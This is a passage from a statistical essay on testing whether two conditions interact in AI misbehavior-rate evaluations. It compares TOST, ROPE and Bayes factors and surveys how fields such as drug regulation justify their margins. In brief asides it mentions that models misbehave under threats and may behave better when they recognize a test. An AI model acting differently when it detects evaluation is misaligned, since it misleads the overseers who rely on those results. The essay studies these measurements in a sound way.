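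Defenders of the exact null reply that nobody has to believe it literally, because it can approximate a narrow interval. This works as long as the interval is narrow compared with the standard error. Suppose the null allows any D within ±0.5 points, all equally plausible. With 500 runs per cell and the same normal alternative (s = 5), BF01 is 2.35, compared with 2.37 for exactly zero. With 10,000 runs per cell, the standard error falls to 0.46 points and BF01 is 1.8 for the interval but 1.1 for exactly zero, so the approximation is no longer safe. An interval of ±5 points is too wide for the approximation even with 500 runs per cell.

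If a safety argument needs only an upper limit on D, a one-sided Bayes factor can compare "D is below +5" with "D is above +5". In the invented experiment, this Bayes factor is about 12 with s = 5 and about 26 with s = 20. The posterior probability that D is above +5 points is 1.5% with s = 5 and 2.6% with s = 20.

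## Do the three methods agree?

With a margin of ±5 points, the methods seem to disagree about the invented experiment, even though they all use the same 2,000 runs:

| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| TOST at the 5% level | p = 0.026 (90% interval −2.4 to +4.4) | Equivalent |
| Kruschke's rule, flat prior | 95% HDI −3.1 to +5.1 | Undecided |
| Bayes factor for exactly zero, s = 5 | 2.4 | Weak evidence for no interaction |
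| Bayes factor for within ±5, s = 5 | 28 | Strong evidence for a negligible interaction |

### Where the differences come from

TOST and Kruschke's rule differ here only in the level of the interval, which is 90% for TOST and 95% for Kruschke's rule. The researcher would accept equivalence if she applied Kruschke's rule to a 90% HDI, and TOST would narrowly fail to show it if she ran each half at 2.5% instead of 5%. Under a flat prior, TOST's two p-values, 0.026 and 0.002, are also the posterior probabilities that D lies beyond each end of the margin, so they add up to the 2.8% posterior probability that D is outside ±5.

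The prior matters too. The Bayes factors in the table use a normal prior with s = 5, while the HDI uses a flat one. With the normal prior, the HDI would be −2.9 to +4.6, and Kruschke's rule would accept equivalence.

The two Bayes factors differ because they test different hypotheses. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs*, an article on medical trials, argues that Bayesians don't need a margin because they can directly measure the evidence that a difference is exactly zero. It calls it counter-intuitive that TOST can declare two treatments equivalent when the interval excludes zero. But an evaluator may care only whether D is small. In the version with 10,000 runs per cell, D was clearly within her margin, yet the Bayes factor for exactly zero was nearly neutral.

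The Bayes factor for a range and the ROPE probability are more closely related. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* points out that researchers can compute the Bayes factor from the same simulated draws that give the posterior. The only extra step is dividing by the prior odds, and most of the dispute about these methods concerns that step.

### A dispute over simulations

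Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions about equivalence*, compared TOST, Kruschke's rule and the interval Bayes factor (the one for a range). They considered two groups of 50 to 500 people, with true differences from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations and margins of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They counted an interval Bayes factor above 3, or above 10 in a stricter version, as a finding of equivalence.

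In small samples, TOST and Kruschke's rule never found equivalence. They generally needed more than 250 people per group to be useful, even with the wider margins. The interval Bayes factor found equivalence more often, so Linde and colleagues recommended it, especially for small studies. But it also produced more false positives (findings of equivalence when the true difference was at or beyond the margin), as they acknowledge in their synopsis on the blog Bayesian Spectacles.

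The article first appeared online in 2021, and Campbell and Gustafson (2021) soon challenged its comparison in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*. A method that declares equivalence more readily will always have more power, so they gave the methods the same false-positive rate before comparing them. They simulated 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of true difference, sample size, margin and prior scale. For each sample size, they chose the HDI level and the Bayes factor threshold that gave 5% false positives when the true difference was exactly at the margin.

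After this calibration, the two Bayesian methods had almost identical power, whatever the prior scale. They also matched a frequentist test that is more powerful than TOST in small samples and practically the same in large ones. But this required settings far from the conventional ones, with HDI levels ranging from 34% to 94% and Bayes factor thresholds from 4 to 196. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that it is futile to use such simulations to argue for one method over another.

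The table shows, for the invented experiment, what calibration corrects. It gives each rule's chance of declaring D negligible at a margin of ±5 points, treating the standard error as fixed at 2.07 points.

| Rule | Largest estimate that passes | Chance of passing if D is 0 | Chance of passing if D is +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% HDI inside ±5, flat prior | 0.9 points | 35% | 2% |
| TOST at 5% | 1.6 points | 56% | 5% |
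| Interval Bayes factor above 10, s = 5 | 2.0 points | 68% | 8% |
| Interval Bayes factor above 3, s = 5 | 3.4 points | 90% | 22% |
| Interval Bayes factor above 3, s = 20 | 5.4 points | 99% | 59% |

Each gain in power comes with more false positives. Under the last rule, even an estimate of +5.4, which is outside the margin, would count as evidence that D is inside it. To match TOST's 5% false-positive rate, the Bayes factor threshold would have to be about 16 with s = 5 and about 79 with s = 20. The observed Bayes factors, 28 and 145 respectively, exceed these thresholds. The 90% HDI with a flat prior also lies within the margin, so the calibrated methods all agree that D is within ±5 points.

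Campbell and Gustafson note that the original study had false-positive rates above 60% with both thresholds when the margin was 0.1 and the prior scale was the middle of three. The prior helps explain this, because it put only about 9% of its probability inside the margin. A Bayes factor of 10 raises that to about 50%, and a Bayes factor of 3 to only 23%. A researcher could therefore report "evidence for equivalence" when, by her own calculation, a difference larger than the margin was more likely.

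This problem remains with small samples. With 100 runs per cell and the same four rates, the standard error is 4.6 points, so TOST cannot pass at ±5 whatever the estimate is. The interval Bayes factor with s = 20 is about 11, which many researchers would call strong evidence. But the probability that D is within ±5 is only 72%, so there is a 28% chance that the interaction is large enough to matter. With s = 5, the same data give a Bayes factor of only 2.7.

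The more powerful frequentist test, which Campbell and Gustafson recommend for very small samples, would not help much here either, so the only remedy is more runs. The test would pass only if the estimate of D were within about half a point of zero. With 100 runs per cell, the estimate moves in steps of one point, so it would have to be exactly zero, which would happen about 9% of the time even if the true D were zero.

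### The reply and the undecided cases

In a reply, *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), Linde and colleagues accept that calibration makes the methods perform similarly but argue that this matters little in practice, because researchers typically use thresholds such as a Bayes factor of 3 or a 95% HDI, and the methods behave differently at those thresholds.

This is a fair description of practice, but it does not support their recommendation for safety research. Evaluators who use a threshold of 3 without calibrating it need to know how often it will lead them to call a harmful interaction negligible. Campbell and Gustafson warn of what happened in sports medicine, where magnitude-based inference became popular before statisticians had worked out its error rates. By the time statisticians advised against it, many researchers had already used it to reach wrong conclusions.

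Another objection is that the original study counted "undecided" and "not equivalent" results together. Linde and colleagues did this to compare all three methods, because Kruschke's rule and the interval Bayes factor can end undecided but TOST cannot. *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, by Göppert, Meyen and Franz, repeated the simulations with the outcomes kept apart and added a frequentist version of Kruschke's rule that uses a confidence interval.

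They again found that the interval Bayes factor had more power, and that adjusting the other methods' thresholds could raise their power to match. But the interval Bayes factor gave undecided results more often when the true difference was outside the margin than when it was inside. It therefore detected equivalence more readily than non-equivalence, and changing its two thresholds symmetrically (from 3 and 1/3 to 10 and 1/10, for example) did not remove this bias.

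The invented experiment has the same bias if the prior is wide. With s = 20, the interval Bayes factor is above 3 for estimates up to 5.4 points and below 1/3 only for those beyond 8.0, so all the undecided estimates are outside the 5-point margin. Thresholds of 10 and 1/10 widen the undecided zone to between 3.9 and 9.2 points, which is still mostly outside the margin. Kruschke's rule with a flat prior is undecided from 0.9 to 9.1 points, a range centered on the margin. With s = 5, the Bayes factor is undecided from 3.4 to 6.3 points, which is nearly balanced around the margin, so the bias in this example comes mainly from the wide prior.

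In a later talk, *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision*, the same team proposed showing which true effects would most likely lead to each outcome at a given sample size. They suggest that Kruschke's rule or its frequentist version might be preferable to the interval Bayes factor. Both of their contributions are conference abstracts without error rates, so the size of the bias in their simulations is unclear. Following their suggestion will also often leave an evaluator without an answer, because the rule is undecided from 0.9 to 9.1 points.

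### What calibration cannot settle

Calibration removes the disagreements that come from interval levels and thresholds, but researchers can still disagree about what to hold constant from one study to the next. Campbell and Gustafson observe that one can reliably tell a frequentist from a Bayesian only by watching how each treats samples of different sizes. The frequentist keeps the same false-positive rate at every sample size, while the Bayesian lets it change.

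TOST suits someone who wants to control long-run errors. If the true interaction is 5 points, TOST will call it negligible at most 5% of the time. It needs no prior, which helps when a model's developer and an outside evaluator would never agree on one.

A researcher who wants a degree of belief asks how probable it is that D is within ±5, given the prior and the data. How high this probability should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. *On the Decision-Theoretic Foundations and the Asymptotic Bayes Risk* (2025) gives the standard rule. If wrongly declaring an interaction negligible is c times as costly as failing to recognize a negligible one, she should declare it negligible only when

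P(D is within the margin | data) > c/(1 + c)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability above 50% that D is negligible is enough. If a false declaration is 19 times as bad as the other mistake, she needs 95%, and if it is 99 times as bad, she needs 99%. In the invented experiment, the probability is 97% with a flat prior and 98.4% with s = 5, so with either prior she would declare D negligible at a ratio of 19 but not at 99.

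This also explains part of the dispute. Bayesian Spectacles favors the Bayes factor partly because its decisions are more balanced when the true difference is exactly at the margin. That is an advantage if both mistakes are equally bad, but it would be a poor reason to choose a method for an evaluator who would have to deal with 500 unexpected cases of misbehavior per 10,000 runs.

The same article constructs a loss function under which Kruschke's rule is the best choice as samples grow. But the function penalizes accepting equivalence when the HDI is outside the ROPE, rather than when D itself is. The function is therefore partly built from the rule it is meant to justify, so it does little to help an evaluator weigh real harms.

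Bayes factors measure relative support, the third idea of evidence, and their defenders have resisted attempts to turn them into tests that control error rates. *Calibrated Bayes Factors Should Not Be Used* criticizes an earlier proposal to control error rates through the choice of prior. It argues that this amounts to a simple significance test and produces a Bayes factor that nobody can interpret. The objection is weaker against Campbell and Gustafson, who adjusted the threshold and left the prior alone, so the Bayes factor of 28 means the same thing whether the threshold is 3 or 16.

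### Matching the method to the claim

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, argue that a result supports a claim only if the method's guarantee fits both the claim and the way the researchers ran the study. They treat "the effect is negligible" and "the effect is exactly zero" as separate claims. Halsey also separates them, recommending equivalence tests and intervals for claims that there is no meaningful effect, and Bayes factors for claims that there is no effect at all.

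TOST is the best main analysis for a published claim that two conditions do not interact enough to matter, because readers with different priors can all use its error rate. If the safety argument needs only an upper limit on the combined rate, the one-sided margin test should replace it. The posterior probability is more useful to an evaluator deciding about one model, as long as she can defend her prior and say roughly how bad each mistake would be. The Bayes factor for exactly zero suits a comparison between a theory that predicts exact additivity and a rival that predicts interactions of a particular size. A researcher who reports an interval Bayes factor should also give the prior and posterior probabilities, since a Bayes factor of 28 looks very different from the same result reported as a rise from 68% to 98.4%.

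Researchers can report more than one method, as long as they don't choose among them after seeing the results. In the invented experiment, any estimate that passes one rule in the table also passes every more lenient rule, so a researcher who runs them all and reports whichever passes has the false-positive rate of the most lenient. If her options are TOST, Kruschke's rule and an interval Bayes factor above 3 with s = 5, she would call a true interaction of +5 points negligible 22% of the time, while readers of her TOST result would assume 5%. If she can also switch to s = 20, the rate rises to 59%.

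To prevent this, she should fix the main method, its threshold and any prior when she sets the margin, and report that method's result even if another method gives a more favorable one. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends printing the 90% interval beside the margin, which also shows the direction of any remaining difference. She should not present agreement between the methods as independent confirmation, because they all use the same estimate and standard error. If a flaw in the experiment has hidden an interaction, none of them will detect it.

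## How have other fields set the smallest effect that matters?

TOST, the ROPE and the interval Bayes factor all require the analyst to choose a margin. The evaluator in the invented experiment chose ±5 percentage points without giving a reason. Psychologists, drug regulators and toxicologists have had to justify their margins, and some of those margins have been in use long enough for their drawbacks to be known.

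### Consequences, theory and perception

The most direct reason for ignoring an effect is that it would not change what anyone should do. For applied research, *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* (Anvari and Lakens) describes comparing an intervention's effect with the change expected without it, the gap it is meant to close, and the cost of other interventions. A margin set this way can justify a decision only for people who weigh the costs in roughly the same way. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018), in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, accept that the margin will therefore vary between researchers, fields and periods. The method often fails in basic research because nobody yet knows how the results will be used.

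A theory can also supply a margin if it implies how large an effect has to be. Lakens and colleagues give the example of a theory that women's faces redden during the fertile part of their cycle because this attracts men. That could work only if men can see the change. Burriss and colleagues measured 22 women and found that their faces did redden, but by less than the naked eye can detect, so the theory failed. But many theories predict only the direction of an effect, and those give no margin.

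When the outcome is something people feel, researchers can ask them whether they noticed a change and compare their answers with the change in their scores. Anvari and Lakens had 775 people fill in a mood questionnaire twice, two to five days apart, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The second time, participants also said whether they felt much less, a little less, the same, a little more or much more positive than before. Scores rose by 0.08 points on average among those who answered "a little more" but fell by 0.18 among those who answered "the same", probably because people tend to report stronger feelings the first time they are asked. The smallest noticeable increase was therefore 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 points. The smallest noticeable decrease was 0.39, so a margin need not be the same on both sides of zero.

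Anvari and Lakens warn against applying these figures to other studies. People's answers also correlated only moderately with the changes in their scores (0.47 for positive feelings and 0.42 for negative ones), below the minimum of 0.5 that other researchers recommend. The method has a more basic limit for misbehavior rates, because an operator might not notice a rise from 9% to 12% in her daily work, even though the additional cases could still do harm.

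### Earlier studies and small telescopes

A researcher who repeats an earlier study can take the margin from that study. Uri Simonsohn proposed the best-known way of doing this in *Small telescopes* (2015). The researcher calculates the effect that the earlier study had a 33% chance of detecting, then tests whether the new data rule out an effect that large. If they do, the earlier study was too small to reliably detect any effect that exists.

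Suppose an earlier AI experiment had reported an interaction from 100 runs per cell, with the same rates as in the invented experiment and a standard error of 4.6 points. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 33% power when the true effect is about 1.52 standard errors, so the margin is 1.52 × 4.6 = 7.0 points. The 90% interval from 500 runs per cell ends at +4.4, which rules out an interaction of 7.0 points. If the earlier experiment had used only 20 runs per cell, the margin would have been 15.7 points, because a less precise original study gives a wider margin. This method can support the conclusion that the earlier study was too small to support its own finding, but not that the remaining effect is harmless.

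Simonsohn (2015), in *Accepting the Null*, says openly that the threshold depends on which effects researchers can detect, rather than which they care about. He compared his method with a Bayes factor whose alternative hypothesis is the effect expected given the original study. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.9 across 100 psychology replications, but only 0.72 among the non-significant ones.

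In one of the disagreements, the conclusion depended on where the line was drawn. An original study of 99 people had found a very large effect of 2.14 standard deviations, and a replication with only 14 people found 0.26. The Bayes factor strongly supported no effect, because 0.26 is far below the effect expected from the original study. Under Simonsohn's method, the replication was inconclusive, because its interval reached 1.14, an effect the original study would almost certainly have detected. Simonsohn prefers his own line but calls this a matter of taste.

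Lakens and colleagues mention other margins drawn from past work. One is the smallest estimate that could have been significant in the earlier study, which would be 9.1 points for the experiment with 100 runs per cell. Another is the average published effect. They suggest the lower end of the interval around that average as a more cautious choice, because published effects tend to be too large.

### Resources and benchmarks

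Sometimes researchers know only how much data they can collect. Lakens and colleagues describe a field whose studies never have more than 100 participants. A study of that size has 90% power to detect an effect of 0.33 standard deviations in a simple test of one average. If a new study rules out effects that large, later researchers learn that they will need bigger samples, but not that the effect is unimportant. The studies of Peruvian students and of white nationalism based their margins on their own sensitivity, so they can support only this kind of conclusion. If AI laboratories set margins this way, two laboratories with different budgets would get different margins for the same interaction.

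Lakens and colleagues advise against using general benchmarks, such as "small" or "medium" effects, to set the smallest effect that matters, and consider them the weakest justification. They cite a review of 112 meta-analyses in communication research, in which only a quarter of effects were larger than a conventional "medium" effect. A researcher in that field who used "medium" as her margin would therefore be treating most of the field's effects as negligible.

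*When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant* (2025) reviews psychological studies that used minimum-effect tests, which check whether an effect is larger than the margin, the reverse of an equivalence test. Many of the studies did not adequately justify the margin, and some did not justify it at all. Some researchers set it after collecting the data, and in other cases it was unclear when they had set it.

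### Claims that two drugs do not interact

Drug regulators have had to set margins because companies need to know what they must show. One drug can raise or lower the amount of another in a patient's blood. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, defines "no-effect boundaries" for these changes in its M12 guideline on drug interaction studies. If the change in exposure (the amount of drug that reaches the blood) falls within the boundaries, it is too small to call for clinical action, such as avoiding the combination, changing the dose or monitoring the patient more closely.

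This definition ties the margin to a decision. ICH prefers companies to derive the boundaries from trial data on how a drug's benefits and side effects change with exposure. A drug that becomes harmful only at three times its usual exposure could then have wide boundaries, while one whose toxic dose is close to its effective dose would need narrow ones. Companies sometimes propose a default instead: the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of exposure with the second drug to exposure without it must lie between 80% and 125%. ICH generally accepts this but calls it "overly conservative for most drugs". (These studies make a single comparison, of one drug's exposure with and without the other. They do not estimate a contrast of four cells like D.)

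The default range comes from the testing of generic drugs. Public concern about these drugs began in the early 1970s with reports of poisoning by digoxin, a heart medicine. According to *Bioequivalence*, a short history, a British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased the amount of drug its tablets delivered. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended two one-sided tests for comparing such products, usually with limits of 80% and 125%.

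The 20% behind these limits was a judgment by the FDA's medical experts, who thought a larger difference undesirable for any drug, according to the preface to an earlier edition of the agency's list of approved drugs. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) likewise cites a clinical judgment that products outside the limits should not reach the market. The upper limit is 125% rather than 120% because the generic and the brand-name drug must each deliver at least 80% as much as the other, which allows the generic up to 1/0.80 = 125%.

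At a 1986 hearing, the FDA considered whether its 20% limit was too lax. Its task force kept the limit, partly because clinical studies have difficulty detecting even a 50% to 100% difference in dose, according to Citeline's *FDA Standard of +/-20% Adequate to Assure Bioequivalence of Generics*. This argument has the same weakness as a margin based on small telescopes, because a difference that studies cannot detect may still hurt some patients. One of the two outside consultants wanted to add a requirement that average exposure be within 10%. The task force saw some merit in this but thought it unnecessary, because only about 1% of approved generics would fail it.

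Later figures support that estimate. The FDA surveyed 224 studies from applications approved in 1985 and 1986 and 127 from 1997, and found average differences in exposure of about 3.5%. A product with a true difference close to 20% rarely passes, because its whole interval has to fit inside the limits. But the surveys covered only approved products, so they show that the FDA seldom approved products with large differences and don't show that a 20% difference would have been safe.

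Regulators set limits tighter than 20% for some drugs. If a small change in dose can cause harm or make treatment fail, European regulators require the interval to lie between 90.00% and 111.11% (Paixão, Silva and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of a Proposed Approach for the Determination of the Bioequivalence Acceptance*). The 1986 task force mentioned the blood thinner warfarin as a case for tighter limits.

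### Keeping part of a known benefit

When an effective drug exists, doctors often cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so companies test a new drug against the established one. If the new drug has other advantages, such as fewer side effects, it only has to be nearly as effective. The FDA's 2016 guidance on these non-inferiority trials uses two steps to set the margin, which is how much less effective the new drug can be.

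Statisticians first use past placebo-controlled trials to estimate the established drug's effect, usually taking the cautious end of the confidence interval. This figure is called M1. A new drug that is worse than the established one by more than M1 might be no better than a placebo. Clinicians then decide what share of the effect the new drug has to keep. The loss they will tolerate is called M2, and it is the margin for the trial.

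Suppose the established drug prevented 4 deaths per 100 patients in past trials, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 5.6. M1 is the lower end of that interval, 2.4. If the new drug must keep at least half of this effect, a common choice in trials of heart drugs, M2 is 1.2. The company then has to rule out a death rate more than 1.2 percentage points above that of the established drug.

Because the first step relies on evidence and the second on judgment, critics can see which part they are disputing. The first step assumes that the established drug still works as well as it did in the old trials. If patients in the new trial do not take their pills, the two treatments will look alike even if their real effects differ. AI experiments can fail in a similar way, which is a reason to include positive controls.

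### A limit on a rare harm

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski found that patients taking rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, had about 40% higher odds of a heart attack. The FDA responded in December 2008 with guidance on new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for the cardiovascular risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

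The lower limit was much more expensive. For two equal groups and a drug that does not change the risk, the number of cardiovascular events (such as heart attacks and strokes) that a trial needs for 90% power is about

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)²/(ln R)²

where R is the limit on the risk ratio. The last column below assumes that 2 in every 100 patients have an event each year.

| Limit on the risk ratio | Events needed | Patient-years needed |
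|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 6,100 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 30,500 |
| 1.1 | about 4,600 | about 230,000 |

With two limits, patients could get a promising drug after the smaller amount of evidence while the company collected the rest. A single limit of 1.3 would have delayed approval, and one of 1.1 would have been impractical for most companies, so the choice of 1.3 was partly a judgment about what trials could achieve. At a base rate of 2 events per 100 patients a year, a true ratio of 1.3 would mean 6 more events per 1,000 patients every year, which is hard to call negligible for a drug that millions of people might take.

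The FDA also warned that an upper limit below 1.8 was not enough. An estimated ratio of 1.5 would still not be reassuring, because the increase could be statistically significant. Researchers should likewise report a statistically significant interaction as real, even if it is small enough to pass an equivalence test.

The trials that followed were very large, and the one for saxagliptin had more than 16,000 patients. They did not find the increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths that the FDA had feared, and several drugs reduced the risk. Saxagliptin passed the test for these harms, but its trial also found more hospital admissions for heart failure, which the main outcome did not include.

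In 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement without fixed limits on the risk ratio. The draft instead calls for broader safety data from at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, including patients who are older or who have heart or kidney disease. That is far less than the 30,500 patient-years in the table. The FDA could ask for less because the earlier trials had made a large cardiovascular risk seem less likely, so the 2008 margin no longer justified such large trials.

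### Additivity in chemical mixtures

Toxicologists have tested the claim closest to "these two conditions do not interact", which is that the effects of several chemicals at low doses add up. Risk assessors often assume this, and experiments usually tested it by looking for a significant departure from additivity.

In 2006 Stork, Gennings and colleagues used equivalence tests instead. Experts were to set the margin in advance by judging which departures from additivity would be too small to matter biologically. The researchers illustrated the method by giving rats five organophosphorus pesticides, separately and in mixtures, and measuring how much the animals moved. They found evidence of additivity in three of four low-dose mixtures.

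The result for the fourth mixture was inconclusive. A finding of additivity applied only to the mixture as a whole, because two of the pesticides could have strengthened each other while two others weakened each other, leaving the total apparently additive. This cancellation cannot happen with only two conditions, because they form only one pair.

Researchers can use this method in AI experiments almost unchanged, but they need a different margin. Toxicologists know something about how much a rat's activity varies from day to day and what a given drop means for the animal. AI researchers have much less experience with what a given rise in a model's misbehavior rate leads to.

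### How far can conventions be trusted?

A critic could object that many of these margins are round numbers kept out of habit. People who work with the 80% to 125% range have called it both too lax and too strict. Lakens and colleagues repeat an older warning against "cookbook" margins that researchers apply without thinking.

One advantage of a convention is that a company cannot widen it after seeing its results. Without one, researchers can decide what counts as small once they know their interval. For example, Simonsohn quotes a World Bank paper on whether financial training changes how often migrants send money home. The effect had a 95% interval from −4.3% to +2.5%, which the paper calls "a relatively precise zero effect". The quoted passage names no limit that the interval had to meet, though the description may well be fair.

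In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (2024), the economist Jack Fitzgerald ran equivalence tests on the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect from 81 recent articles in leading economics journals. He used lenient margins, in one version treating effects of up to 0.2 standard deviations as negligible. For the average claim, between 36% and 63% of the estimates still failed, depending on how he ran the tests. Failing means that the data could not rule out effects larger than the margin.

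Fitzgerald also surveyed researchers about what failure rate they would accept. Lowering the rate to that level would require margins so wide that nearly 75% of published estimates in economics would count as practically zero. Few economists would agree to that, so widening the margins cannot justify most of these claims.

Lenient margins are useful for this kind of criticism because an estimate that fails a wide margin would also fail any narrower one. They are much less useful for defending a claim, since an estimate can pass a wide margin without ruling out an effect that matters. A researcher whose interaction passes at ±5 points still has to explain why almost 500 additional cases of misbehavior in every 10,000 runs would not matter.

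## How small an increase in misbehavior can be ignored?

The evaluator in the invented experiment needs a reason for her margin of ±5 percentage points. She could base the margin on the number of extra incidents she can tolerate, a limit on the combined rate, the size of the separate effects, or a comparison with a reference rate. For the same 2,000 runs, these approaches give margins from 0.001 to 4.5 points.

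| Basis of the margin | D is negligible if it is | p-value | Shown to be negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten extra incidents in a million situations | below +0.001 points | 0.69 | No |
| Combined rate of at most 12% | below +3 points | 0.17 | No |
| Half the smaller separate effect | within ±1.5 points | 0.40 | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the predicted rate | within ±4.5 points | 0.045 | Yes |

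These p-values are calculated as if the additive prediction of 9% and the threat's separate effect of 3 points were known exactly. Accounting for the uncertainty in both changes the last verdict to "no".

### Counting extra incidents

An interaction adds incidents only in situations where both conditions are present and the model has an opportunity to misbehave. The largest D that an operator can ignore is therefore

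margin = extra incidents she can tolerate per year / relevant situations per year

With a tolerance of ten incidents and one million relevant situations, the margin is 10/1,000,000, or 0.001 percentage points. A true D of +5 points would cause 50,000 extra incidents. An operator with a tolerance of ten could justify a margin of 5 points only if she expected no more than 200 relevant situations a year. (At the invented rates, showing that D is below 0.001 points would take billions of runs per cell.)

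This margin relates most directly to harm, but it assumes that D is the same in use as in the test. This is rarely safe to assume for scenarios that researchers built to elicit misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in the first versions of their evaluations, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. The rates they then measured depend partly on those changes.

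Such changes can also distort D. If a researcher adjusts the wording only in the cell with both conditions, she may settle on wording that happens to work there, which would inflate D. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by testing their changes on randomly chosen combinations of conditions.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a test result places no limit on the rate of harm in use without an assumption that connects the two, because situations that are rare in the test might make up most of the model's real work. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts had a similarity score of about 0.18 with each other but less than 0.06 with the users' queries. The users' queries were mostly ordinary, so this does not show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

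The margin can change greatly with the connecting assumption. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 of the million situations resembles the test scenarios, and that the model never misbehaves in the others. The interaction then matters in only 100 situations, so a tolerance of ten incidents allows a D of 10 points in the test. An operator would need records of real use to choose between a margin of 10 points and one of 0.001 points.

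The experiment can also underestimate D. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, acknowledges in its safety framework that a model may change its behavior if it recognizes a test. A model that behaves well for this reason could have a larger D in use.

### Working back from a limit on the rate

Suppose a developer will not release a model if its misbehavior rate with both conditions exceeds 12%. Additivity predicts 9%, so D can be at most 12 − 9 = 3 points. This margin is one-sided. The invented experiment does not meet it, because the 90% interval for D extends to +4.4 points.

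If the decision turns only on the combined rate, the evaluator does not need to estimate D. She can run the cell with both conditions and check whether the upper end of its 90% interval is below 12%. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per cell is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V/M²

where M is the margin, here 0.03, and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cells she uses. If the true D is zero, the combined rate is 9%, and the two tests need these numbers of runs:

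| Test | V | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rate is below 12% | 0.0819 | 563 | 563 |
| D is below 3 points | 0.2054 | 1,411 | 5,644 |

The interaction test needs ten times as many runs and gives less assurance about the release. The prediction of 9% comes from three estimated rates, and its 90% interval runs from 6.4% to 11.6%. If the true additive rate were 11%, a D of +2 would be inside the margin but bring the combined rate to 13%.

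If the evaluator avoids this problem by calculating the margin from the same runs, as 12% minus the observed additive prediction, she is back to testing one rate. The condition D < 12% − (G + T − N) simplifies to B < 12%, so the other three cells drop out. With 50 cases in 500 runs, the upper end of the interval for B is 12.2%, so the invented experiment narrowly fails this test too.

Testing the interaction is still worthwhile if she wants to rely on separate tests later. A bound on the combined rate applies only to the model and scenarios she tested. If she has shown that D is small in several models, she has some reason to predict the next model's combined rate from its separate rates. A study with 12 conditions, like that of Järviniemi and colleagues, has 66 pairs, and running every pair for every new model would be expensive.

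### Limits that developers and governments have published

Few published documents contain a rate that could serve as the 12% in this example. xAI set two in its December 2025 framework. Its models had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and their dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

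A limit of 1 in 2 is very lenient. In the invented experiment, it would set the margin for D at 50 − 9 = 41 points. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls both thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 gives neither figure in its section on accepting risks. That section says the company will "incorporate appropriate safety margins" and make an overall judgment.

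*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a Chinese government standard, requires at least 90% of a generative AI model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed types of risk. The standard, which took effect in November 2025, calls for manual checks with at least 1,000 test questions. Its limits for training data are stricter. Developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and after filtering, at least 96% of manually checked items must pass.

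A 10% limit would leave the invented experiment a margin of only 1 point for D. An evaluator who adopted this limit would also have to allow for chance. If she accepted an observed rate of up to 10% in a single check of 1,000 answers, a model with a true rate of 11% would pass about 17% of the time. To keep the risk of passing below 5% for every model with a true rate above 10%, she would have to require an observed rate of about 8.5% or less.

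### Protecting the explanation

A researcher who studies why models misbehave may have no operator or release decision in mind. She claims that the conflict and the threat each contribute separately, and she needs to know how large an interaction would make that claim misleading. She can judge the interaction's size against the smaller of the two separate effects, which in the invented experiment is the threat's, at 3 points.

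If D were −3, the threat would add nothing when the conflict was present, and if D were +3, it would add 6 points instead of 3. Either would change the explanation, so the margin has to be two-sided and a fraction of 3 points. If the margin is half of that, ±1.5 points, the threat can add between 1.5 and 4.5 points when the conflict is present. The conflict adds 4 points alone and can add between 2.5 and 5.5 with the threat, which is a smaller change in proportion.

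The threat's effect of 3 points is an estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.3, so a margin of half the effect could be from 0.4 to 2.6 points. Taking the margin from the same runs also favors a finding of no excess, because if chance raises the rate with the threat alone, the margin widens and the estimate of D falls.

The researcher can allow for this by testing the ratio directly. The threat adds B − G when the conflict is present and T − N when it is absent. She claims that the first figure is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the second. For the upper end, she tests whether B − G − 1.5 × (T − N) is below zero. The estimate is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 points, with a standard error of 2.4, so p is 0.42. The data are far too imprecise to support the claim, but they do show that the threat adds something when the conflict is present (p = 0.01).

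Choosing half is a judgment, as it was in the heart-drug trials that had to preserve half of a known benefit. A researcher could defend a third or a quarter just as well. This kind of margin is also not based on how much harm the misbehavior would do. If each condition alone added 30 percentage points, a margin of half the smaller effect would be 15 points. An interaction of that size would mean 1,500 extra cases of misbehavior per 10,000 runs, so a result within this margin would not be evidence of safety.

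### Comparing with a reference

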